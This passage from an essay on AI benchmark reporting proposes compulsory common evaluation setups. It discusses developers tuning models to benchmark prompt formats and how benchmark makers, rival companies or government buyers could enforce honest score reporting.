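A harder case is a model that runs in the common setup but loses a feature it normally relies on. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, scored 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3 without retained reasoning. Sol could still play, so this isn't a portability problem. OpenAI could reasonably add a second score with retained reasoning switched on, but it would still have to report the 7.8%. Companies will dislike having to report such scores, and they may sometimes be right that the common setup has become unrealistic. The benchmark's maker can then update the setup and rerun the older models,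 at some expense.

#### Tuning towards the common setup

Once a setup is compulsory, companies have a reason to train models to do well in it. A model could learn the exact format of the 5-shot prompt without becoming more useful. Intel's compiler shows that this kind of tuning can happen with restricted scores as well as unrestricted ones.

Keeping questions private helps against the crudest form of adapting to a benchmark. FedScoop reports that Scale AI, a data company, held back the questions in DualChem, a chemistry benchmark it developed with the NIST centre, because models "overfit" to widely distributed tests. But developers can still adapt a model to a public prompt format. Averaging scores across several common setups would make this less worthwhile and the ranking more reliable.

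Another check, based on SPEC's test for specials, is whether a new model that gains ten points on a benchmark also improves on an independent test of the same skill. If it doesn't, the gain is suspicious. This evidence is weaker than SPEC's because SPEC's committee can inspect programs and repeat a run with one compiler method switched off, while nobody can switch off one part of a finished model's training. A model might also improve on only one of the tests because they measure slightly different things.

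#### No body to enforce it

No organisation has the power over AI model scores that SPEC and MLCommons have over hardware scores. Those two control a licence or a trademark, so they can punish a company that misuses a score. Anyone can download MMLU, run it however they like and advertise the result, and the researchers who wrote the questions have no practical way to withdraw a misleading score.

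Benchmark makers with private questions have more power, because companies need their cooperation to get an official score. As a condition of testing, ARC Prize could require companies to include the Standard score in any launch table that has a Provider Adapter score, and to use the same type of score for every model in the same row of the table. A few such agreements would cover many of the benchmarks that companies most want to advertise.

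Rivals could do much of the checking, as they do in MLPerf. OpenAI and Google each have the staff and the motive to find mistakes in the other's table, but neither can currently demand the records behind the other's scores. A voluntary agreement to hand over prompts, settings and raw answers within ten working days would give them access, although companies would have to protect private questions and might refuse to reveal parts of their harnesses. As in MLPerf, rivals may also have little reason to challenge a lenient rule that benefits them all.

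Large customers could push companies to report both scores without any new organisation. NIST expects its practices to inform decisions about buying AI systems, and a government department could ask bidders for both scores in its tenders. Until buyers or benchmark makers insist, any company that adopts the convention alone will be at a disadvantage, because it would have to publish the comparisons its model loses while its rivals could keep choosing the ones their models win.
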